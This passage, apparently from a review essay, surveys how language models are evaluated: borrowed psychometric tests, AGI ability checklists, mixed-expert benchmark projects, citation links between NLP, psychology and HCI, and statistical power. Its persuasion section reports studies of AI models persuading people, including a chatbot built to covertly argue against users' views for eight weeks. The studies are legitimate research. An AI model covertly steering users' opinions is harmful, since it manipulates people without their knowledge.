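The questionnaire succeeded partly because answering it influenced what the models did next. Its questions described a policy, such as avoiding losses, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. When the task took place in a separate conversation, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy and remained mainly where behaviour was stable anyway, as with stereotypes. Students often start new conversations, so the university would need results from separate ones. It would often learn more by testing the behaviour directly.

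Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, came to a similar conclusion with tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores of 17 models were moderately reliable when the researchers varied the questions and prompts. But according to Sühr and colleagues (2025), the models' rankings on these tests didn't match their rankings on real tasks.

### Advice from people who test children and animals

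Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask them to explain their answers, so they have had to find other ways to rule out simple explanations. Michael Frank (2023), who studies how children learn, and the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova (2025) recommend that researchers take similar precautions with language models by using control conditions, writing new items, and separating competence (what the test-taker can do) from performance (what it did on this occasion).

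Tests of theory of mind need control stories. In a typical test story, Anna puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. Ben moves it to a cupboard, and Anna comes back. Someone who follows what Anna believes will say she looks in the drawer. But a program that always names the first hiding place would get all 20 of 20 such stories right, and a researcher might conclude that it understood beliefs. In a control version, Anna stays and watches Ben move the chocolate, so the right answer is the cupboard. The program would get all 20 control stories wrong, which would bring its overall score down to 50%, no better than guessing between the two places.

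A model could also do well on a psychological test because it has learned the answers, since, as Freiesleben points out, its training data may contain many published tests. People rarely study for a theory-of-mind test, so its developers had no reason to guard against memorised answers. Researchers can check for this by writing new items. If a model gets 95% on published stories and 60% on new ones of the same difficulty, the second figure is the better estimate of its ability. Personality tests have no right answers to memorise, but familiarity may still matter. Meyer and colleagues found less bias on personality tests than on the risk tests, and suggest that models' training data contain more about personality tests.

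Low scores can also mislead. A three-year-old may fail because the question is too long, and a model may fail because it has to answer with a single letter, which lowered scores in ChatBench. A fair test would use several formats and check whether the failure persists. Researchers could misuse this by changing the format until the model passes, so they should choose the formats in advance and report the results for all of them.

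### General intelligence and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory draws on a large survey of research on human abilities that Carroll, the psychologist behind the ALPAC experiment, published in 1993. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with at least the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. The paper's co-authors include many machine learning researchers and Kevin McGrew, a psychometrician who helped develop the theory.

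They divide cognition into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. Each area has smaller tasks, many adapted from tests for people, that anyone can give to a model and grade by hand.

| Area (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
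| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in storing new memories. No ordinary adult has a profile like this, which is a reason to be careful with any test that infers one ability from another.

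Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights, which don't come from the theory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting lets high speed make up for having no long-term memory. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine areas shared the remaining 70%, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a form of amnesia could score 90%, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

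Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, raises the more basic problem that a checklist counts abilities, whereas "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlation between them. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Krakauer found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical human data. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The later models were better at almost everything, yet general intelligence, by the psychological definition, had weakened. However, the 64% figure comes from only four models. Such a correlation also describes a group, so it can't show whether any one model is generally intelligent.

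The ten areas also may not be the right ones for machines. Ilić and Gignac, who could not fit the theory to models' scores, preferred to call what the models shared "achievement". Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, likewise find better evidence of artificial achievement and expertise than of artificial intelligence. The distinction matters because a person can score highly by training for the test. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that AI must progress in a line from narrow skills through human-level intelligence to something greater. On that view, a system that was very capable in ways people aren't could score low on a checklist of human abilities.

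Freiesleben starts with the human theory anyway because readers will understand words such as "reasoning" in their human sense. That is a good argument for using the theory to choose tasks, but it doesn't justify assuming that a model with a high reasoning score has the other abilities that usually accompany reasoning in people.

Google DeepMind's alternative, described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), still compares systems with people. It uses its own list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Burnell and colleagues want to use private tasks that an independent party has checked, and to give a representative sample of adults the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A system's score would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. This would answer several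 objections to borrowed tests, since the items would be new and the human results wouldn't come from a decades-old manual. But it is still a plan, and its example profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues also say that attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests.

The two proposals also differ on what counts as part of the test-taker. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, although they admit this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues treat many such additions as workarounds that hide a missing ability. The choice can greatly change a result. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, in the test organiser's software and 99.9% in OpenAI's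 own software, which improved its memory.

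## What have mixed teams built, and how did they divide the work?

*A Definition of AGI* lists a psychometrician as an author, but the list doesn't show which decisions he made. Other projects have better records of who decided what. Some of their teams brought in mathematicians, health organisations or professional fundraisers, who know their subject well but may have no training in evaluation.

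### The measurement group at Microsoft Research

Twenty people wrote *Position*, the paper that adapted a four-level framework from political science. Most worked at Microsoft Research, and others, such as Abigail Jacobs, at universities. Some had worked together for years. Jacobs and Hanna Wallach had written *Measurement and Fairness*. Wallach, Su Lin Blodgett and Alexandra Olteanu were among those who had used measurement modelling to inspect the four stereotype benchmarks, and Blodgett and Wallach had helped edit the proceedings of the 2021 workshop on HCI and NLP.

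This continuity probably helped the group apply one idea from fairness research to the evaluation of generative AI. But a list of 20 names doesn't show who supplied the social science and who the machine learning. The group has also mainly produced methods and critiques, which provide little evidence about how to run a mixed project from start to finish.

A project in India recorded more of the process, and it let people outside research help decide what the test should measure.

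### Samiksha: health questions from the people who ask them

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a procedure for building benchmarks with the communities that will use a chatbot. The team tried it on health advice between June and August 2025. Three organisations ran the project. The Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have a say in AI, came up with the community-centred design. Karya, which offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities, recruited the participants and collected the data. Microsoft Research India advised on methods.

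The researchers began by interviewing five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. They had planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversations. The organisations were unpaid and could spare only a few hours. The researchers used the interviews to draw up eight health topics and four criteria for a good answer: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

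The organisations didn't always agree. One favoured reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references. They also reported that community health workers liked short answers, but patients and carers preferred longer ones.

Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question was whether papaya leaves really help against dengue. Another was what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A medical exam probably wouldn't include the second question, because part of the difficulty is within the family.

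Finally, 23 workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from three models. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on the four criteria, recorded spoken explanations, and chose the better answer from each pair. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same task. The workers and the judge models roughly agreed on which models were better on average, and all put Llama 3.1 last. But in the paired comparisons, the workers preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

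For individual answers, the two judge models' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other but at only about 0.13 with people's scores, which means that one set of scores accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Hamna and colleagues conclude that judge models can't replace people here. That is a sensible precaution, but the low correlation doesn't show that the people were right. The judges gave nearly everything top marks, which by itself tends to lower a correlation, and the workers, who weren't medical experts, said they found accuracy hard to assess.

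The communities had more influence over the questions than over the form of the test. The health organisations stressed that a chatbot should first ask for missing details, because people often leave them out, as the Oxford medical trial also found. But Samiksha allowed each model only one reply per question, so it couldn't properly test this behaviour. The team also adapted 260 questions from a real chatbot's logs into each language, then left them out of the evaluation, partly because they depended on earlier messages. The benchmark therefore contains questions that people wrote for it, which tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice.

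The 15 writers may not represent the communities the organisations work with, which include poor and rural people. All of them used chatbots regularly, and 14 had more than a high-school education. Examples in the instructions also influenced their questions. After reading an example about a snakebite, they wrote several questions about rat bites.

### CheckMate: mathematicians at the keyboard

Experts can also help by using a model themselves. For *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024), a team from Cambridge, Oxford, MIT and five other institutions, built CheckMate, a program in which a participant tries to prove a theorem with a model's help. After up to 20 exchanges, the participant rates each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness.

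The researchers chose 54 undergraduate problems from six areas of mathematics, set the rating scales, and hid which of three OpenAI models was answering. The volunteers, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, picked an area and decided what to ask, producing 261 rated interactions. Three specialists who co-authored the paper (number theorist William Hart, computer scientist Wenda Li and Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers) then questioned GPT-4 however they liked.

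Correctness and helpfulness scores were strongly correlated (0.83) in the preprint by Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), but they sometimes differed. One GPT-4 reply scored 2 for correctness because it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness because it contained the outline of a valid proof and named the right theorem. Some fully correct replies scored lower for helpfulness because they were long-winded.

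The same person gave both ratings, so part of the 0.83 correlation between them may reflect a single overall impression. Some participants who had doubted they could solve a problem rated wrong answers as completely correct. Others already knew the proof and had to imagine what help a less experienced person would want. Collins and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the conversations as well, to separate what users believed from what was true.

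The specialists could investigate why GPT-4 failed, which the ratings alone couldn't show. Hart asked it to prove that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))).

GPT-4 treated the expressions under all the square roots as identical. Hart suggested removing one root at a time. Squaring both sides gives 9 = 1 + 2 × 4, so the next root equals 4. Squaring again gives 16 = 1 + 3 × 5, so the root after that equals 5, and a pattern appears. GPT-4 followed the suggestion but made algebraic and numerical errors on every attempt. A low correctness rating would have recorded the failure, but Hart could tell that GPT-4 was held back by school algebra rather than by the depth of the mathematics.

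Gowers noticed that when asked for an example with certain properties, GPT-4 tended to offer one immediately and justify it afterwards, often wrongly, instead of first working out what the example had to look like. More encouragingly, Li found that GPT-4 recognised that a proof it had given for positive numbers failed when he supplied a negative one. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but this division of work is still useful because volunteers can show how often a behaviour occurs while specialists investigate its cause.

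### Persuasion: one conversation or eight weeks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford led a much larger project, with researchers from Stanford and the London School of Economics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a statement of who did what. Kobi Hackenburg designed all four experiments with input from three colleagues and did the statistics with advice from two of them. Ed Saunders led the building of the chat platform. The statement lists contributions by person, not by discipline, so readers can't divide the decisions neatly between computer science and psychology.

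People outside the research team also made some of the choices. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, and a fundraising company helped the researchers choose a charity its staff knew well. Both choices favoured the human persuaders, which makes the AI's advantage more convincing.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

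| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to messages about as short and slow as the debaters', the models' lead in persuasiveness over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

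In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase from talking to a professional fundraiser.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

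All these participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who then tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

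Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the first effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point and the second to a 21-point change in support for a policy.

The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject arose. Its average effect therefore depends on both opportunity and persuasiveness:

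average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached.

The average shift would be 1 point if the covert arguments reached everyone and moved them by 1 point, or if they reached only a tenth of people and moved those people by 10 points. The first case would mean that covert arguments hardly work. The second would mean that they work fairly well on people who happen to discuss the subject, and a chatbot that raised it more often might have a larger effect.

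Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This argument is strong for chatbots people choose to use for other purposes, but weaker for a campaign that texts voters and gets some of them to reply. The eight-week experiment is more relevant to a government worried about covertly biased assistants, while the donation experiment is more relevant to a charity deciding whether to replace its fundraisers in text chats. In each case, the choice of how the conversation would begin largely determined which question the researchers could answer.

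### Watching a team consult its experts

Published methods sections usually describe the final procedure and omit most of the arguments and abandoned attempts. To see those, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues carried out an ethnography for *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026). In an ethnography, a researcher spends an extended period among the people being studied.

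Szymanski joined a team at a private American university for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025. The team was building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. She observed 70.8 hours of work, followed the team's messages, and interviewed the developers and the teaching experts, who worked at the university's teaching centre. The three developers were themselves a mixed team, with a project manager trained in HCI, a technical lead who specialised in language models, and a software engineer.

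The developers first wanted recordings of real advice sessions, but these would have intruded on confidential conversations. They staged four sessions instead and found the transcripts too few and too messy. After that, they consulted the experts at three points:

| Task | What the experts did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Providing examples | Eighteen experts answered a simulated lecturer's questions, producing over 130 dialogues | The developers used them as patterns for 1,000 synthetic dialogues, which they didn't check directly before training the chatbot |
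| Setting criteria | Experts revised the developers' draft in three 90-minute workshops | The wording and scales became clearer, but the structure hardly changed |
| Grading replies | Experts rated the chatbot's conversations | They found it tedious, so the developers and a judge model took over |

The experts' knowledge reached the final system, but at each stage the developers turned it into something they could use without the experts. Some of this was reasonable, since 130 dialogues were too few for training and expert time was expensive. But it gave the experts less chance to notice mistakes. In the workshops, they saw that the judge model's scores sometimes differed from their own, but they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see new scores, as one expert asked to do.

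After the workshops, the developers believed they knew roughly how the experts would grade. They adjusted the judge model's prompt until its rankings were closer to both the experts' assessments and their own. Where the developers had misunderstood the experts, they could have written the same misunderstanding into the prompt, and the resulting agreement would have looked reassuring.

The developers also used the criteria to compare InstructAI with a standard GPT model. The technical lead explained that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, the criterion might not be important, and the team would try another. Dropping such criteria makes sense when looking for differences between two models, but it would be a bad way to decide what lecturers need. If both chatbots always protected a lecturer's confidentiality, that criterion wouldn't separate them, but the team should still check it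 in case the next version failed.

### Would a single-field team have done worse?

None of these projects compared a mixed team with a team from one field. InstructAI's project manager guessed that the developers' own criteria would earn six out of ten and that experts could raise this to about nine, but the team didn't measure whether they did.

The projects also overrepresent successful collaborations, because teams that break up early rarely publish a paper. Szymanski and colleagues partly avoided this problem by observing a project before anyone knew how it would turn out, but they followed only one team at one university and stopped before the chatbot's release.

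Some useful comparisons would have taken little extra work. InstructAI's developers had both their own draft criteria and the experts' revision, so they could have graded the same replies with each and asked teaching experts who had not attended the workshops which grades were more accurate. The Samiksha researchers could have written a second set of health questions without consulting anyone and checked whether the three models ranked differently. If the rankings were the same, the community's questions might still reveal faults that the researchers' questions didn't, but they wouldn't be needed to choose a model.

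Comparing whole teams would take more work. Several teams of each kind would need the same task, time and budget, since a single mixed team might do better only because its members were more skilled. Even with three mixed and three single-field teams, the mixed teams would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. Judges would also have to avoid favouring either field's idea of a good evaluation. They could check which team's test best predicted an outcome that both fields accept, such as whether patients given a chatbot's advice sought the right care.

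## How much do the three fields work together?

Individual projects can't show how common collaboration is. Measuring that would require checking which field each author trained in and what they contributed, across a large sample of evaluation papers. Nobody seems to have published such a study for language models. The available evidence is mostly about looser contact, such as citations and workshops.

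### What NLP papers cite

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, analysed 76,745 papers from 1965 to 2022 in the ACL Anthology, NLP's main archive, and the 3.1 million citations in them. They sorted the cited works into 23 fields using labels assigned by a program. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. The average paper made about 41 citations, of which roughly one was to psychology.

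To track how varied the citations were, the researchers calculated a diversity index:

index = 1 − Σ p²,

where p is the share of citations that go to a field, and Σ means adding up the squared shares of all the fields. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. Suppose 80% of a paper's citations go to computer science, 10% to linguistics and 10% to psychology. The index is then 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.34. It would be 0 if every citation went to one field and about 0.96 if they were spread evenly over all 23.

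According to the paper's abstract, NLP's index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. It is unclear from the abstract whether this index covers citations that NLP papers made or received, but the detailed results give nearly the same figures (0.59 and 0.31) for citations received. For citations made, the index reportedly fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average across all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

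The paper reports an index of 0.57 for all the citations NLP papers made, but the shares above give an index of about 0.32. The direction of the change is much clearer than its size, because computer science's share of these citations rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

The index is also a poor measure of psychology's influence, because the largest field dominates it. If psychology's share doubled to 5.2% at the expense of linguistics, the index would rise by only about 0.001. Wahle and colleagues found a steep rise in psychology's share of citations outside computer science, but citations outside computer science fell from 46% of the total in 1990 to 17% in 2020. Psychology's share of them could have grown from 6% to 15% while its share of all citations stayed at 2.6%. Wahle and colleagues give no figures for the rise, so it isn't clear whether psychology's share of all citations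 increased.

Wahle and colleagues call NLP's lack of engagement with other research an "indictment" of the field, but part of the decline in engagement may reflect NLP's growth. In 1980, when there were few NLP papers to cite, 5% of NLP's citations went to other NLP papers. By 2020 the figure was 40%, and in 2022 it matched the average rate at which the 23 fields cite themselves. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but point out that other fields also grew without such a large rise in self-citation. However, few of those fields started as small as NLP, so the comparison doesn't rule out growth as a cause.

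Psychology seems to receive less attention from NLP than from other fields. NLP's 2.6% is five percentage points below the average for the 23 fields. That average includes psychologists citing other psychologists, so the gap would be smaller if only outside fields were counted.

### Psychology in papers on language models

Those data end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers later research, drawing on 25,843 papers from seven leading AI and NLP venues, almost all from 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,962 papers that mentioned language models in the title or abstract, 1,006 (25%) cited at least one work that a research database classed as psychology but not as computer science. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 2.6%, which is a share of citations, not of papers.

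The number of psychology citations rose markedly from around July 2023, then more slowly in the second half of 2024. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the release of open models such as Llama 2 made psychological experiments easier to run. But researchers were also writing many more papers about language models. By 2024 these made up over 60% of the papers at the main NLP conferences, according to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025). The rise in total citations therefore doesn't show that the typical paper drew more on psychology.

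The two most-cited psychology papers introduced versions of kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters. Spearman's paper on correlation and Likert's on rating scales are also in the top ten. An NLP researcher who cites a kappa paper when reporting agreement has borrowed a method from psychology but may have read nothing else in the field. Other uses require more knowledge of psychology. Three of the ten works are about theory of mind, and some researchers have used the principles of cognitive behavioural therapy to simulate patients.

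These 1,006 papers would be a good place to start counting mixed teams. Someone could draw 200 at random and check how many have an author trained in psychology. If 20 did, the share for the whole set would probably be between 7% and 15%. The authors' departments would be a quick but imperfect guide, since some psychologists work in computer science departments or at technology companies. Jiang and colleagues are a mixed team from a computer science department and a psychology department.

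### Citations between HCI and NLP

Neither count measures how much NLP researchers use HCI. Wahle and colleagues' 23 fields include HCI only as part of computer science, so replacing ten references to machine learning papers with ten to HCI papers would usually leave the diversity index unchanged. Jiang and colleagues left out HCI venues, though they think some of the work on education and mental health appears there.

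In *Do HCI and NLP Interact?*, Karamanis, Schneider and colleagues (2009) counted citations between the two fields in the 2007 issues of the five NLP journals and five HCI journals with the highest impact factors. In each field, four of the five journals didn't cite the other field's journals at all. Citations to the other field made up at most 0.77% of any journal's total. Most of them concerned speech and dialogue, which is also the subject of PARADISE, a method for predicting callers' satisfaction.

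The researchers then read five papers from a 2008 conference on software that helps biologists search and organise scientific texts. The only HCI reference they found was to a textbook, but several of the papers described experiments with users. Wang and Matthews compared ways of helping people enter information into a biological database. A tool that offered a list of suggestions saved more time than tools with better F1 scores, because those tools often suggested nothing and left people to search for themselves. An HCI researcher might have designed a similar experiment. Fields can therefore use similar methods even when they rarely cite each other, just as citations to kappa can make NLP researchers seem more engaged with psychology than they are.

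The journal count is old, and it leaves out conferences, where both fields publish much of their work. Nobody seems to have repeated it for the years since ChatGPT's release. Papers on language models have become more common at the CHI, UIST and UbiComp conferences, but HCI researchers can study a chatbot without reading NLP research or working with NLP researchers.

Neighbouring fields within computing also tend to cite each other infrequently. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared citations among NLP, machine learning and computer vision with what would be expected if researchers cited papers at random. Between 2022 and 2024, each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected, and in nearly every case cited the others much less than expected. If NLP and vision researchers cite each other so little despite training similar kinds of model, low figures for HCI would not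 be surprising.

### What NLP researchers say they want

In mid-2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether the field should give greater priority to "insights and methods from relevant domain sciences", such as sociolinguistics, cognitive science and HCI, and 82% agreed. On average, respondents predicted that 53% of their colleagues would agree. Only 11% chose the correct range, 80 to 100%.

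Underestimating support could discourage people from acting on it. Michael and colleagues point out that early-career researchers may avoid a subject they consider important if they think reviewers won't value it. Respondents also underestimated how many of them thought the field focused too much on improving benchmark scores. The average prediction was 65%, but the actual figure was 88%.

These results come from 327 people, about 5% of those who had published at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years. People who care about other fields may have been more likely to answer. The sample also leaned toward the United States, home to 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of NLP's main professional association. Most respondents worked at universities, where 85% agreed with the statement, compared with 68% in industry. Giving the two groups equal weight would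 lower the overall figure to about 77%, still far above the prediction.

Agreement is less informative about what respondents wanted. Someone who hoped for more sociolinguistics and had no interest in HCI would still have agreed. It is also easy to agree that other people should change their priorities. Michael and colleagues suggest that the answers may be partly wishful thinking. In their view, many researchers are dissatisfied with larger models and benchmarks, but few know how to get useful results from another field. They didn't test this explanation, but it would account for strong support alongside so few citations.

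### Workshops where the fields meet

Researchers have organised workshops on connecting the fields' evaluation methods since before large language models. *Designing Speech and Language Interactions Workshop* (2014), held at CHI, included the question of how to connect HCI's methods with those of speech processing. Speech researchers commonly compared a program's transcript with one made by a person, but the organisers argued that a perfect match didn't guarantee a useful system. They asked whether HCI researchers could propose more meaningful measures that a machine could still calculate. They also hoped to work towards design guidelines. These were plans, so they don't show whether anyone later adopted new measures or guidelines as a result.

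The workshops on HCI and NLP that began in 2021 left more of a record. Blodgett and colleagues wanted NLP researchers to learn how to involve people meaningfully in their work, and hoped both fields would find new questions. The first workshop had 25 papers and published 18 of them in its proceedings. One of the other seven, on machine translation for teams working in different places, was presented in its title as an HCI and NLP collaboration. The 2022 workshop's call for participation invited papers on collaboration itself, including tensions, unstated assumptions and lessons learned.

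The workshop's fourth edition, in 2025, had 38 papers, 25 of them in its proceedings, ACL's *Fourth Workshop on Bridging Human–Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing* (2025). (ACL is the Association for Computational Linguistics, NLP's professional association.) One paper was about evaluating grammar-correction tools by estimating how long people would need to fix the text afterwards, much like Carroll's timing of his raters. Two of the five original organisers, Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio, were still involved. At least five authors from the first workshop were on the 2025 programme committee, which reviews submissions.

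The workshops have therefore helped sustain a small community. Growth from 25 papers to 38 is modest, given how much research on language models increased over the same period. The lists of papers also don't include the authors' training, so they can't show how many came from mixed teams.

All four of these workshops took place at NLP conferences, so researchers who attend only HCI events could easily miss them. In2Writing, a separate workshop series on writing assistants, avoids this by alternating between HCI and NLP conferences each year (*The Fourth Workshop on Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants*, 2025).

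The workshop "Human-centered Evaluation and Auditing of Language Models" (HEAL) was held at CHI in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Auditing means examining a system for problems such as bias. The organisers of the first workshop, *HEAL* (2024), wanted HCI and AI researchers to rethink evaluation together in response to what they called an "evaluation crisis". One keynote speaker, the NLP researcher Wei Xu, discussed combining human judgement with cheaper automatic methods. The other, Sherry Tongshuang Wu, works in both HCI and NLP and helped organise the 2025 workshop.

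HEAL's 2024 papers were non-archival, so they didn't count as formal publications. Authors could present unfinished studies and publish them elsewhere later, or bring work they had already published. This made it easier to take part, but it also makes the workshop's effect on research harder to trace. If a paper appeared at an NLP conference a year later, it's hard to tell whether a conversation at HEAL improved it.

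Demand for events that bring these fields together seems strong. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, proposed a CHI workshop on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, and invited psychologists as well as HCI and AI researchers. They described HCI as "notably absent" from earlier workshops on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Their 2025 workshop at an AI conference received more than 100 submissions, and a related meeting at CHI drew over 100 people and filled the room. They had reason to emphasise this interest because they were proposing another workshop, but the attendance figures do show that it existed.

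To test whether workshops lead to collaboration, researchers could compare participants' joint papers before and after they attended. A rise alone would be weak evidence, because people who choose to attend are already looking for partners. A better comparison would include applicants who didn't get a place. Shen and colleagues mention many people who couldn't join their events and asked for the materials instead, so such a group may already exist for some workshops.

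## What gets in the way of collaboration?

At a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, psychologists, linguists and NLP researchers discussed how people and language models produce text. In the workshop report, *Text Production and Comprehension by Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Dux Speltz (2025) says the root cause of these disciplines' lack of a common framework is their "traditionally siloed nature". That may be right, but the report gives no data to support it, and calling the disciplines "siloed" mostly restates the problem. There is better evidence for some specific obstacles.

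### Words that sound shared

Although people often blame poor cooperation on researchers from different fields using the same word for different things, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) found that the criteria researchers chose for intelligence did not differ significantly between fields. The survey collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. Of the ten criteria offered, respondents most often chose generalisation (86%), followed by adaptability and reasoning (83% each).

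The fields differed on whether current language models were intelligent. Overall, 29% of respondents thought they were, compared with about 45% of those in cognitive science and 14% in computational linguistics. About 56% of students and 23% of senior researchers agreed. Most of the HCI researchers agreed, but there were only eight of them.

These results don't fit the simple explanation based on vocabulary. Two people can both require reasoning and still disagree about whether a model shows it by solving a familiar type of puzzle. The survey may also have made the fields look more alike than they are by supplying a one-line definition of each criterion. A mixed team that agrees to test "reasoning" should therefore also agree on what result would convince each member that a model can reason.

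Other words cause trouble within a single field. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who research, build or evaluate systems that generate text, and surveyed another 61. One interviewee said that linguists separate fluency from grammaticality, but that most people in NLP don't know the distinction. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical, but most readers stumble over it, so a linguist and an NLP researcher rating its "quality" could give it opposite scores.

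"Reproducible" can also mean different things to HCI and NLP researchers. For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 researchers who had written HCI papers about systems that use language models. Many were satisfied if someone could recreate the interaction with a different model. One who also knew NLP said that NLP researchers need the exact model, settings and prompts because they make progress through small improvements on earlier results. Two reviewers who both demand reproducibility could therefore reach different verdicts on the same paper.

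The obvious remedy is to write definitions down, as Wallach and colleagues recommend. This takes little effort, but it works only if the definitions are specific enough for collaborators to see where they disagree.

### How much evidence is enough

NLP researchers sometimes dismiss user studies as too small, but their own human evaluations have the same weakness. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examines statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real difference. In its opening example, 65% of all people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. A study of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant preference, while a study of 25 has about a 30% chance.

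Small studies also overstate the differences they detect. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must prefer B for the result to be significant on a standard test. Every study of that size that finds a significant preference for B will therefore overstate the true figure of 65%. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see only differences that are too large.

Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a leading NLP conference in 2019. In 69% of the comparisons, people had rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design used three raters per item. Under typical conditions, that design could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Some benchmarks were also too small. On MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, a new model needed a lead of about 1.6 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result,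 but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points.

Card and colleagues used mixed-effects models, a standard tool in psychology, to allow for differences between raters and between items. They also published code so that other teams could calculate statistical power before collecting data. Few teams seem to have taken this up, judging by Mei and colleagues' review of more recent papers.

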